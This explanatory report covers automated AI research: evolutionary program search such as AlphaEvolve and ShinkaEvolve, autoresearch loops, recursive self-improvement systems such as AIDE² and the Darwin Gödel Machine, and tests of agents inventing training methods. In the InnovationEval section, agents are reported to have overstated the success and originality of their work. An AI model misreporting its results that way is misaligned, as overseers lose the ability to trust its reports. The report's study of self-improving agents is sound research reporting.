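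In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), evolution's advantage over random search grew as tasks became harder and good programs became rarer. In a blog post about the work, Real and Liang (2020) reported that as few as one in 10^12 programs were good and that evolution's advantage reached a factor of tens of thousands. On tasks that a weighted sum could not solve, random search found no good programs. *AutoML-Zero* attributes evolution's advantage to partial improvements that selection can keep and build on.

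In the harder tasks, the correct answers came from a hidden two-layer neural network with random weights. When the tasks used only one such network, evolution produced a program with that network's weights written into it. When they used 100 networks with different weights, no fixed set of weights could match them all, and evolution produced a program that learned the weights by backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each weight contributes to the error. The researchers had allowed only the operations that a two-layer network trained this way needs, but evolution still had to put them in a working order.

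Real and colleagues removed that help in their main experiment. They started from empty programs, allowed up to 58 operations in each part, and used tasks that involved telling two classes of CIFAR-10 images apart. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program did better on pairs of classes that the search had not used than a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. After further tuning, the best program scored 84.06% on full-size images, against 82.22% for the two-layer network and 77.65% for a simpler linear method. They had tuned both of these baselines with the same total computation. The program also beat both on three other image datasets.

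The best program contained several techniques people had already discovered. It added noise to its inputs, multiplied inputs together, scaled each gradient to a fixed length, and made its predictions with weights accumulated throughout training. Evolution also adapted to the task. When the researchers cut training from 100 passes through the examples to ten, all 30 runs produced a learning rate that shrinks over time, a standard method for fast training, compared with only three of 30 runs with the longer training. With ten classes instead of two, 24 of 30 runs set the learning rate from the average of the network's own weights, and the researchers did not know why.

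The programs AutoML-Zero found were modest by the standards of the day. The random architectures from the DARTS space averaged 97.03% accuracy on the harder problem of telling all ten classes apart. AutoML-Zero could not have found those architectures, because its programs handled one example at a time and could not express convolution, the operation image networks depend on. Real and Liang acknowledged that the search had not yet produced a fundamentally new algorithm.

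NAS and AutoML-Zero show a trade-off in how much human knowledge to build into the search space. In NAS, people built in most of their knowledge, and a random draw was already nearly as good as the search's answer. AutoML-Zero took that knowledge out, so random draws failed and cumulative selection became essential, but the search mainly rediscovered what people had known for decades. Neither result rules out a search that starts from current knowledge and goes well beyond it. Such a search would need a space large enough to contain new ideas and an evaluator that is accurate and takes little compute.

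### What became of NAS

Researchers first worked on the evaluator. *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) collects tables of finished training runs and models that predict the results of other runs. Researchers can then look up or estimate a network's score instead of training it, and can simulate a whole search with little compute on an ordinary processor. This makes it practical to repeat each comparison many times, as the 2019 critics had asked.

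The leading labs publish few details of their frontier language models' architectures, so it is hard to tell whether these owe anything to NAS. People designed the transformer architecture from which the models descend. Automated search did find at least one small component that many open language models use inside their layers, a function called Swish. Researchers at Google found it this way in 2017, although others had proposed the same function earlier.

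More recent NAS systems use language models to propose architectures. In *PhaseNAS* (2025), a small language model suggests varied architectures until one passes a set score, and a larger model then refines the promising ones. Both models choose from components that people have defined. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), an automated planner also writes the search space. It lists 10 to 20 parts of a network with four to eight alternatives for each, which allows between about a million (4^10) and 10^18 (8^20) architectures. The search tests at most 160 of them before the final training. With so few tests, the result depends heavily on which alternatives the planner lists, a choice that human experts made in the NAS systems of 2019.

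## How do evolutionary coding systems such as AlphaEvolve find better programs?

An evolutionary coding system uses a language model to rewrite a program, tests each new version, and builds on those that score well. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is the best-known example. Like AutoML-Zero, it relies on cumulative selection, but its edits come from models trained on human code and text rather than from a random generator.

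### Replacing random edits

A small change to a neural network's weights usually changes its behavior only slightly, but a small change to a program often alters what it does completely, as Lehman, Jain and colleagues observed in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022). Random edits are therefore a poor way to improve code. Programmers instead make several edits that fit together. To imitate them, Lehman and colleagues used a language model trained on changes that programmers had made to files on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, along with short messages describing the purpose of each change. Given a file and a new message, the model writes a plausible change.

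They first tried the model on a short function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They introduced up to five bugs, by misnaming the four variables and changing the two to a three, and gave each method a single edit to repair everything. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially as they added bugs, and with all five it failed in all 100,000 tries. The language model could repair all five at once, although it had only 300 million parameters. This test measures only the proposer. In a full search, random edits could have repaired the bugs one at a time if the evaluator gave credit for each repair.

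Lehman and colleagues then put the model inside an evolutionary search for Python programs that build simulated walking robots out of masses and springs, a task that was not in its training data. The search sorted the robots into 1,728 categories by height, width and mass, and kept the robot that walked farthest in each category. Each run started from one simple hand-written program and tested 1,024,000 edits. Most runs filled nearly every category. The search worked even better after they trained the model further on edits that earlier runs had kept.

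*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to open problems with a system called FunSearch. In one of these, the cap set problem, the goal is to choose as many points as possible from a grid in which every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, without any three lying on a line (lines may wrap around the edges). FunSearch evolved a short function that gives each point a priority, rather than searching for the points directly. A fixed, human-written program then added points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line.

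FunSearch prompted a language model with two earlier functions in order of score, and the model wrote the next one. It ran several separate populations to keep the search from settling on one idea too early. Every four hours it discarded the worse half and restarted each discarded population with the best program from a surviving one. It found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any found before, though only four of 140 runs reached that size. The results took about a million samples from the model. Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought the model made little use of information about the problem and served mainly as a source of varied, valid code "with occasionally interesting ideas".

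### AlphaEvolve's loop

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the new system as a substantial enhancement of FunSearch:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it changes | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to test one candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many AI chips in parallel |
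| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Effect of larger language models | No benefit | Better results |

The loop runs as follows:

1. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator that returns one or more scores. The starting program has to run, but it can be crude.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent from its database of earlier programs, along with several others as inspiration.
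3. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, some instructions and any background that the user provides, such as equations or research papers.
4. A language model replies with changes, each consisting of a passage to find and its replacement. Novikov and colleagues used two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones.
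5. AlphaEvolve applies the changes and runs the new program on tests of rising difficulty. A program that does badly on an early test goes no further, which saves compute.
6. The new program enters the database with its scores, and the loop returns to the second step.

The database keeps good programs of different kinds, an idea from the robot search, and divides them into separate populations, an idea from FunSearch.

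Novikov and colleagues illustrate a single round with an image classifier that is 86.2% accurate. The prompt contains the classifier's code, its scores and an earlier, less accurate version. The model's reply describes the network as too small, increases its main blocks from three to six, and adds weight decay, a standard method that keeps a network's weights from growing too large. The model's proposals are therefore not blind in the strict sense, because they draw on evidence that such changes tend to work. The evaluator still has to test whether they work in this case.

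### Packing 26 circles

One of AlphaEvolve's test problems was to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. In the simplest version of the search, a candidate is a program that outputs 26 centres and radii. The evaluator checks that every circle lies inside the square and that none overlap, then adds up the radii.

A crude starting program could draw a five-by-five grid of circles with radius 0.1 and fit a 26th circle into a gap between four of them. The middle of the gap is 0.1 × √2 from the four surrounding centres, so the 26th circle has a radius of 0.1 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.041. The score is 25 × 0.1 + 0.041 = 2.541. Suppose the language model adds code that shifts the circles slightly and keeps any shift that lets the radii grow. If the new program scores 2.6, it enters the database and later prompts can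 build on it. If its circles overlap, it fails the check even if the idea was sensible.

AlphaEvolve raised the best known score from 2.634 to just over 2.635, a gain of less than a tenth of a percent. For many problems of this kind, Novikov and colleagues evolved programs that search for an arrangement rather than programs that specify one directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best arrangement found so far. Early programs tended to make large gains from a poor start, and later ones specialised in fine adjustments.

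Some results required AlphaEvolve to build on a long series of changes it had kept. Since 1969, the best known method for multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of numbers that also extends to larger grids had needed 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 and works for complex numbers. It reached this method by making 15 successive mutations to a standard program that searches for such methods by gradient descent. The changes included random noise to widen the search and a penalty that pushes the numbers used in the method towards whole or half-integer values. Across 54 grid sizes, AlphaEvolve beat the best known method in 14 cases, matched it in 38 and fell short in two.

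### What each part contributes

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve and compared the results at equal compute on matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. In the version without evolution, the language model received the same starting program every time, so it could not build on earlier successes. In the version without context, the prompt left out the background on the problem. Both versions did worse than the full system on both problems.

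Three other changes, tested only on matrix multiplication, each made AlphaEvolve's results worse: using only a small language model, limiting edits to one function, and removing the step in which the model improves its own instructions.

Performance fell without evolution, which suggests that cumulative selection helps even when the model proposing changes already has a lot of knowledge. Performance also fell with the small model, which suggests that the model's knowledge matters too, something FunSearch's results with larger models had not shown. But none of the tests replaced the model with random edits, so they do not measure how much its knowledge contributes in total. They also do not show whether a simpler way of using the same models would work as well.

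### ShinkaEvolve

Google did not release AlphaEvolve's code, and other groups built open systems on the same principle. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later study of AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems, lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve among them. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes a system, developed at the company Sakana AI, that changes three parts of the loop to reduce the number of candidates a search has to test.

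One change is to the choice of parents. A program's chance of selection is proportional to

s × 1/(1 + N),

where s rises from 0 to 1 as its score rises relative to the population's median, and N is the number of offspring it already has. In the circle-packing run, a program that scores 0.1 above the median has s = 0.73. With no offspring its weight is 0.73, but after three offspring it falls to 0.18. A median program that has never been a parent has a weight of 0.5, so the search is then nearly three times as likely to pick it as the better one.

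ShinkaEvolve also screens out near-copies before testing them. It converts each program into a list of numbers and compares the lists. If a new program is more than 95% similar to an existing one, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful. The system uses several language models and shifts more of its requests to those whose edits have brought the largest gains.

On the circle problem, ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598, slightly above AlphaEvolve's result, after testing only 150 programs. Its best program starts with a spiral arrangement, refines it with a standard optimisation method and occasionally moves circles at random to avoid getting stuck. This run's evaluator allowed errors of up to one millionth, but reducing each radius by 0.00000001 made the solution exact. When Lange and colleagues used AlphaEvolve's exact checker from the start, the search needed more programs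 but again reached 2.63598 to five decimal places.

They also compared ways of choosing parents. Always returning to the starting program gave the worst results. Always using the best program so far worked well at first, but progress soon stopped. The weighted choice did best. Researchers have since used ShinkaEvolve as a baseline for newer systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), for example, presents an open system that beat both ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets.

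Lange and colleagues also used ShinkaEvolve on a problem in AI research. Many large language models contain groups of small networks, called experts, and send each piece of text to only a few of them. Training needs an extra penalty to stop the model from sending nearly everything to the same experts. To score each version of this penalty that ShinkaEvolve wrote, the evaluator trained a small language model with 64 experts and measured its errors and how unevenly it used the experts. Because each test required a training run, the search had only 30 rounds.

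The winning version kept the standard penalty and added a term for experts that receive less than 0.1% of the traffic (an equal share would be about 1.6%). Lange and colleagues then trained a larger model, using about 70 times the computation of one search test, and the new penalty again did better than the standard one. They caution that the two models had similar designs and that even the larger run was short. Still, the example shows that a search can improve part of language model training with a few dozen tests if it starts from a good human design.

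### Improvements to Google's own AI development

Google has used AlphaEvolve on the computers, chips and software that train its models. One task was to assign jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if much of its processor is idle. AlphaEvolve found this rule for scoring a machine:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

where c and m are the shares of the machine's free processor capacity and free memory that the job would take. The job goes to the machine with the highest score. If it would take half of each, the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. If it would take 80% of the processor capacity and 20% of the memory, the score is −(0.8 + 0.2 + 0.25 + 4) = −5.25. The rule therefore tends to avoid machines where one resource would run out long before the other.

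AlphaEvolve tested candidate rules in a simulator built from past workloads, and engineers checked the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It had been in use for over a year when Google DeepMind published its launch announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Novikov and colleagues preferred the rule to a neural network partly because engineers could read and debug it.

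Another task was to speed up a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on an AI chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training, and AlphaEvolve looked for better ways to divide the work into pieces. The result made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, which is the most that any speedup of it could have saved. Novikov and colleagues report that the search took days, while engineers had needed months for such work. AlphaEvolve also made FlashAttention 32% faster for one configuration of a transformer model that runs at scale on GPUs.

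The chip result was smaller. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's next AI chip, and the designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly. But the software that converts such circuit descriptions into networks of logic gates independently made the same improvement. Novikov and colleagues called the gains to AI development moderate, and estimated that improvements took months to feed into the next version of AlphaEvolve.

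A year later, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published in May. In two days it found better rules for deciding which data a computer should keep in fast memory, which had previously taken people months. It also cut by 20% the extra data that Spanner, a Google database, writes to storage. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models while improving the model's quality. In July, after a private preview that began in December 2025, Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers, according to Beyer's *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (2026).

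### The need for an evaluator

In these successes, a computer could score each candidate automatically. Much of AI research lacks this kind of scoring, and Novikov and colleagues name the need for it as AlphaEvolve's main limitation. The scores also have to show partial progress. Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered theorem proving a poor fit for FunSearch because it was unclear how to score an incomplete proof.

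Computing time also limits the search. Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 hours of computing per candidate feasible, so testing 1,000 candidates would take 100,000 hours. Parallel computing shortens the wait, but a change has to pass its test before later changes can build on it. If each test took a month, the 15 mutations behind the matrix multiplication result would have taken 15 months. Byrnes's argument about slow tests therefore still applies to ideas whose value can be seen only in a full-scale training run. A search has to test them on small models, and researchers then have to check that the results hold for large ones.

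Other parts of AI research do not produce a score, such as choosing which problem to work on, explaining why a method succeeds, and deciding what a good result would be. AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade qualities such as simplicity, but Novikov and colleagues had not optimised it for problems that depend on such grades.

Even when a score is possible, people have to design it. Customers of AlphaEvolve's cloud version write their own evaluators. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that the experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scores led it to valid solutions. AI agents that plan and run their own experiments can take over some of this work.

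## How much AI research do automated experiment loops do now?

In an experiment loop, an AI agent changes training code or a method, runs it, reads the result and decides what to try next. AlphaEvolve's language models also write changes, but a surrounding program decides which earlier versions they see. An agent in an experiment loop makes more of these decisions itself. By late 2026, such loops could tune existing code very well when people gave them a score to improve. They did much worse when researchers asked for a new technique, and people at the leading laboratories still set the direction of research.

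AI companies often describe automation by how much code AI writes, but that figure includes code that agents write after an engineer has decided what to try. Research becomes an automated search only when the agent makes that decision too.

### Autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released a simple loop called autoresearch in March 2026. It trains a small language model with 630 lines of code. A plain text file gives the agent its instructions, including what it must not change and when to stop. According to VentureBeat, the agent repeats these steps:

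1. Read the training code and form a hypothesis, such as that a different learning rate or number of layers would help.
2. Edit the code accordingly.
3. Train the model for a fixed time, typically five minutes on one GPU.
4. Measure the model's loss on held-out text.
5. Keep the edit if the loss fell, and undo it otherwise.

The loss is measured in bits per byte, roughly the number of yes-or-no answers the model would still need to identify each byte of text, so lower is better. Because training time is fixed at five minutes, an edit can lower the loss either by helping the model learn more from each example or by letting it train on more examples. In one overnight run, the agent carried out 126 experiments and lowered the loss by 2.8%, from 0.9979 to 0.9697.

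Karpathy then left the agent to work on a 12-layer model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. He applied all 20 to a larger model, where they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. He had thought the project was already well tuned. Kahn (2026) notes in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the larger model was still fairly small.

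The agent mostly corrected and adjusted known components. For instance, it caught mistakes Karpathy had missed in how the code scaled attention (the operation that lets a model draw on earlier words) and in regularization (which discourages a model from memorising its training text). One user worried that so many experiments would fit the model to quirks of the held-out text. The gain on the larger model is some evidence that this didn't happen.

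Other people soon extended the loop. Varun Mathur, head of the company Hyperspace AI, connected 35 agents that ran 333 experiments in one night and shared their successes. When one agent found that a standard rule for setting a network's starting weights cut the loss by 21%, 23 others adopted it within hours. In 17 hours the agents also arrived at techniques that researchers had needed nearly eight years to develop. But these techniques appear in many papers and programs, so they were almost certainly in the training data of the agents' language models, and the agents may have just recalled them.

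Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives each new model a similar task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The gap between 52-fold here and 11% in Karpathy's project is probably due more to the starting code than to the agents, since code that a person can speed up fourfold in a day has a lot of room for improvement.

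It is less clear that such gains carry over to training large models. The company Prime Intellect let 18 AI models work on a training speedrun, a contest to train a small model in the least time, for up to eight days each with eight GPUs per run. It valued the task as a test of research ability, but was not strongly convinced that the resulting methods would scale or be used in real training. In its earlier experiments, agents had struggled to come up with new ideas, possibly because they concentrated on code changes people had already submitted. Prime Intellect therefore withheld those changes this time.

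### Agents that rewrite agents

Autoresearch improves a small model but leaves the agent that runs the experiments unchanged. In *recursive self-improvement*, an AI system improves itself, and the improved version then makes further improvements. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a strict form of this, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only if it can prove that the rewrite will help. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that such proofs are generally impractical, so later systems test their rewrites instead.

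One automated experiment loop is the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), which Sakana AI developed with researchers at the University of British Columbia, including Jeff Clune. It starts with a single coding agent that rewrites its own code. The system tests the new version on programming problems and adds it to an archive. Later rewrites can start from different agents in the archive, so a version with a modest score may still lead to a much better one.

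Sakana AI reports that the system more than doubled its score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software, gaining 30 percentage points. The language model behind the agents stayed the same, so the gain came from the code around it.

That score measures how well an agent fixes other people's software. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses it as a stand-in for the ability to improve an agent, because both are programming tasks. The full system also did better than a version in which the original agent made all the rewrites. This suggests that the improved agents were better at rewriting agents, but they were becoming better programmers, and programming is only part of AI research.

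AIDE², which the company Weco AI announced in July 2026, applies the idea to agents that do AI research. It changes an agent's *harness*, the code around a language model that controls what the model reads, which solutions it works on and how it checks them. Each round runs as follows:

1. An outer agent reads the code of the best research agent so far, along with earlier versions and their grades, and proposes a rewrite.
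2. The rewritten agent works on a fixed set of tasks: training models, writing algorithms for competition-style puzzles, and improving other agents' harnesses. It has a fixed budget in dollars for each task, which covers both the language model and the cost of running its solutions.
3. The agent sees a public score for each solution it tries. When the budget runs out, it submits one solution per task.
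4. AIDE² scores these solutions on private data that the agent has never seen, and averages the scores to give the agent's grade.
5. If the grade beats the best so far, the rewritten agent becomes the starting point for the next round.

Because the budget is fixed, a better grade means an agent used the same money better, rather than spending more to run more experiments. The outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and all the research agents ran on the less expensive Gemini 3 Flash.

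In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The run began from a pared-down version of an older Weco agent. Weco's own research agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749, so about three-fifths of the gain only matched what human engineering had already achieved. Two more full runs kept only two and four rewrites.

Much of the improvement concerned how the agent searches. The original always worked on its highest-scoring solution, a habit that had also stalled progress in the ShinkaEvolve experiments. The final agent divides its attention among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites. In most steps it chooses between them with a standard formula, whose usual form is

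average score + √(2 ln n / n_s),

where n is the number of steps so far and n_s the number spent on that strategy. Suppose that after 20 steps one strategy has averaged 0.70 over 12 tries and another 0.60 over three. The first gets 0.70 + 0.71 = 1.41 and the second 0.60 + 1.41 = 2.01, so the agent tries the second, about which it knows less. Every five steps it also takes its best solution and continues it under a different strategy.

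Another change saved money by shortening the prompts, which left more of the budget for trying solutions. The original agent put the full history of its attempts into most prompts, so they kept growing. The final agent uses a short summary, which made a typical prompt about seven times smaller on one benchmark and about 50 times smaller on two others. If at least 15% of its attempts have bugs, the agent also adds up to three recurring error messages to its prompts. Another addition was a penalty on suspiciously high scores, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on finished runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose.

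Selecting the best of 100 agents by grade will partly reward luck, so Srikanth and colleagues also used four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection. The final agent matched or beat Weco's human-engineered agent on all four. One involved the core of a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem absent from the selection tasks. The final agent and an earlier one, from step 47, found nearly the same improvements to the weather model in every run, while the original agent and the human-engineered one found a comparable solution in at most one run out of three. The later rewrites did not help on every benchmark, since the step-47 agent did better than the final one on two of the four.

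### Did the improved agent improve things faster?

These results show that the rewritten agents were better at research tasks. Weco's human-engineered agent proposed every rewrite, so the results don't show whether the rewritten agents were also better at rewriting agents.

Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately in what they call the ignition test. They ran the outer loop six times for 50 steps each, always starting from the step-47 agent. That agent proposed the rewrites in three runs, and the human-engineered agent proposed them in the other three. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The step-47 agent reached its final range after about 20 steps and the human-engineered agent after about 40, but the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

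More runs would settle the question, but they would be very expensive because every step requires a new agent to work through the whole set of tasks. Luck also affects both the solutions an agent finds and the scores they receive. If a poor rewrite gets a lucky score, all later rewrites build on it. Even a clear success would not have changed the underlying language model. A better harness lets a model use its abilities more fully, but a new generation of models also requires better training methods.

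### Looking for a new training technique

The research group Epoch AI used an evaluation called InnovationEval to test whether agents could invent a training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Agents had to develop a new technique for post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial training on text, and beat a strong existing method. Owen and Bye then compared the gain with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

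Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. It had to come up with the idea, write the code, run the experiments and analyze the results by itself. Owen and Bye first tested two models that had not been trained on the SDPO paper. They then tested newer models that probably had been, and finally gave one of the first two models the full text.

| Model | Knowledge of the SDPO paper | Result |
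|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | No improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably from training | The highest score, from a partial copy of SDPO, but below the paper's |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably from training | Tried SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments |
| Claude Fable 5 | Full text supplied | Below the paper's score |

On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and part of its score came from luck across repeated, nearly identical runs. Comparing results at similar training times and excluding the gains from repetition lowers the figure to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying methods already available to the model. Both agents overstated the success and originality of their work in their write-ups, so people had to check everything.

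The agents had a score to improve, as in autoresearch, so the lack of one does not explain their failure. Models that knew the answer still fell short of the published result, so a shortage of ideas was not the whole problem. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck too. The five-minute experiments in autoresearch test one small edit at a time, whereas a new training technique may need several parts to work together before it shows any benefit. An agent that drops the technique after a few bad results, as Fable 5.1 did, will not get those parts working together.

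One technique is a small sample, and the standard was high because researchers publish the ideas that worked. Many human attempts to invent a training technique presumably fail too. Owen and Bye also stress that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have. Newer models have appeared since.

A separate test at Princeton University found similar weaknesses. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese article from the publisher of *Nature*, describes how Sayash Kapoor and colleagues took the research questions of two papers submitted to a leading AI conference. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to build a fault detector for a type of neural network. An AI system based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of computing for each question. It then wrote a paper, and the researchers who wrote the original paper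 marked it.

The system ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck on errors, reviewed the literature competently and made some modest findings. But the authors gave its papers scores of only two and one out of six. It settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't backtrack when a method failed, and judged its own work too leniently. As results disappointed, it narrowed its claims until they said little, and it left much of its time and computing power unused. Some other researchers blamed the harness and thought tighter controls would solve part of the problem. AIDE²'s gains from changes to search and memory make that plausible.

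### What the laboratories report

Anthropic distinguishes between carrying out research and directing it. In engineering, people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. In research, Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in its ability to choose goals. People chose the problem and the scoring method even for Anthropic's automated researcher of April 2026, which designed its own experiments.

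By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

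A controlled experiment gives firmer evidence of how much AI speeds people up. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that further trains a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup from switching to the newer model. People directed the work in both groups, so the result concerns better assistance rather than autonomous research.

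Anthropic has also tried to measure how well models choose what to do next. It collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn while investigating an open-ended problem with Claude. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. These results suggest that newer models choose better than older ones. They do not show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly. The test also covered only steps within investigations that a person had started.

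OpenAI reports a similar division of work. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher, which would still work under human supervision, by March 2028.

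By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the people's. The number of experiments per researcher running them also reached a record in August, though the available computing power had grown too. But the agents still needed help. Over six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

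OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, including deciding what to work on, writing code, running experiments and analysing results. High-level planning made up a minimal share. This measure probably understates the agents' influence on planning, since a decision may take one sentence while the code to carry it out takes a thousand lines. But OpenAI says that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

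OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up by less than the rise in its counts of code and experiments. As agents take over some tasks, the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. Computing power is another limit. Even so, many people at the company have the impression that agents are meaningfully speeding up its research.

Evaluating results may limit automation as much as choosing goals does. An expert told Der Spiegel (2026) that people still decide which part of the code AI should improve, and that an open-ended loop may stop after its first round if the AI cannot tell whether its work is good. Autoresearch and AIDE² avoid this problem because people supplied their scores.

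Anthropic argues that automation could greatly speed up research even if people still choose the goals. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Autoresearch and AIDE² support this view, since both made useful gains through many small changes. InnovationEval counts against it, because agents failed to match the results of SDPO even when given the paper. SDPO was a single new training technique, far short of a breakthrough like the transformer.

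## How blind is a search when a language model proposes the changes?

A simple calculation shows how selection and the language model's knowledge combine, but a search's record score does not show how much each contributed.

Suppose the effect of a change on a program's score follows a normal distribution with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, so that about one change in 44 helps and the rest do harm. A search has time to test 10,000 changes. If it tests them all on the starting program, the best one will on average be 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of −2 + 3.85 = 1.85. If it instead runs 100 rounds of 100 changes, with each round starting from the best program so far, the best change in a round will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. That is a gain of about 0.5 per round, or 50 in total.

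A proposer with more knowledge might raise the mean to −1. The single batch of 10,000 then gains 2.85, only one point more than before. The 100 rounds gain about 1.5 each, or 150 in all, because the one-point improvement applies in every round.

This calculation assumes that gains add up and do not run out. In real problems, good changes often become rarer as a program improves, and the score may have a ceiling. If that ceiling were 1.5 points above the starting score, the single batch would reach it about nine times in ten, and cumulative selection could add little.

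### Sampling without selection

ShinkaEvolve and similar systems have elaborate rules for choosing which programs to build on. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two methods that have no such rules. Independent sampling prompts a language model for a complete program up to 2,000 times, with no attempt influencing any other, and returns the best. Sequential sampling generates 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran successfully, and includes them with their scores in the prompt for the next 20. After ten generations it starts over, for up to six runs in all. Neither method favors high-scoring programs until it picks the final answer.

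Gideoni and colleagues tested the methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Each method could spend $20 per problem on Google's Gemini 2.5 models and received the same short prompts. Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems and tied with it on two, while sequential sampling beat it on four and tied on two. On circle packing, ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598, sequential sampling 2.63590 and independent sampling 2.632. For the kissing number in 11 dimensions, both simple methods found arrangements of 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found 402, but people already knew of one with 592. ShinkaEvolve's selection rules added little at this budget, although it had only one run per problem, so a difference of a problem or two could be luck.

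The pattern held in other areas. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a program built for machine learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimisation puzzles with 50 programs each.

Selection by score even did harm when the scores were unreliable. Gideoni and colleagues compared agents that several automated searches had designed for a mathematics competition. Each agent was a series of up to ten calls to a small language model. The searches scored each design three times on 30 questions and picked the best. On the next year's questions, all the chosen designs did worse than a majority vote, in which the model answers the same question five or ten times and the most common answer is taken. The searches had mostly picked designs that had scored well by luck. When Gideoni and colleagues retested promising designs more thoroughly,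 independent sampling found one about as good as a vote over ten answers.

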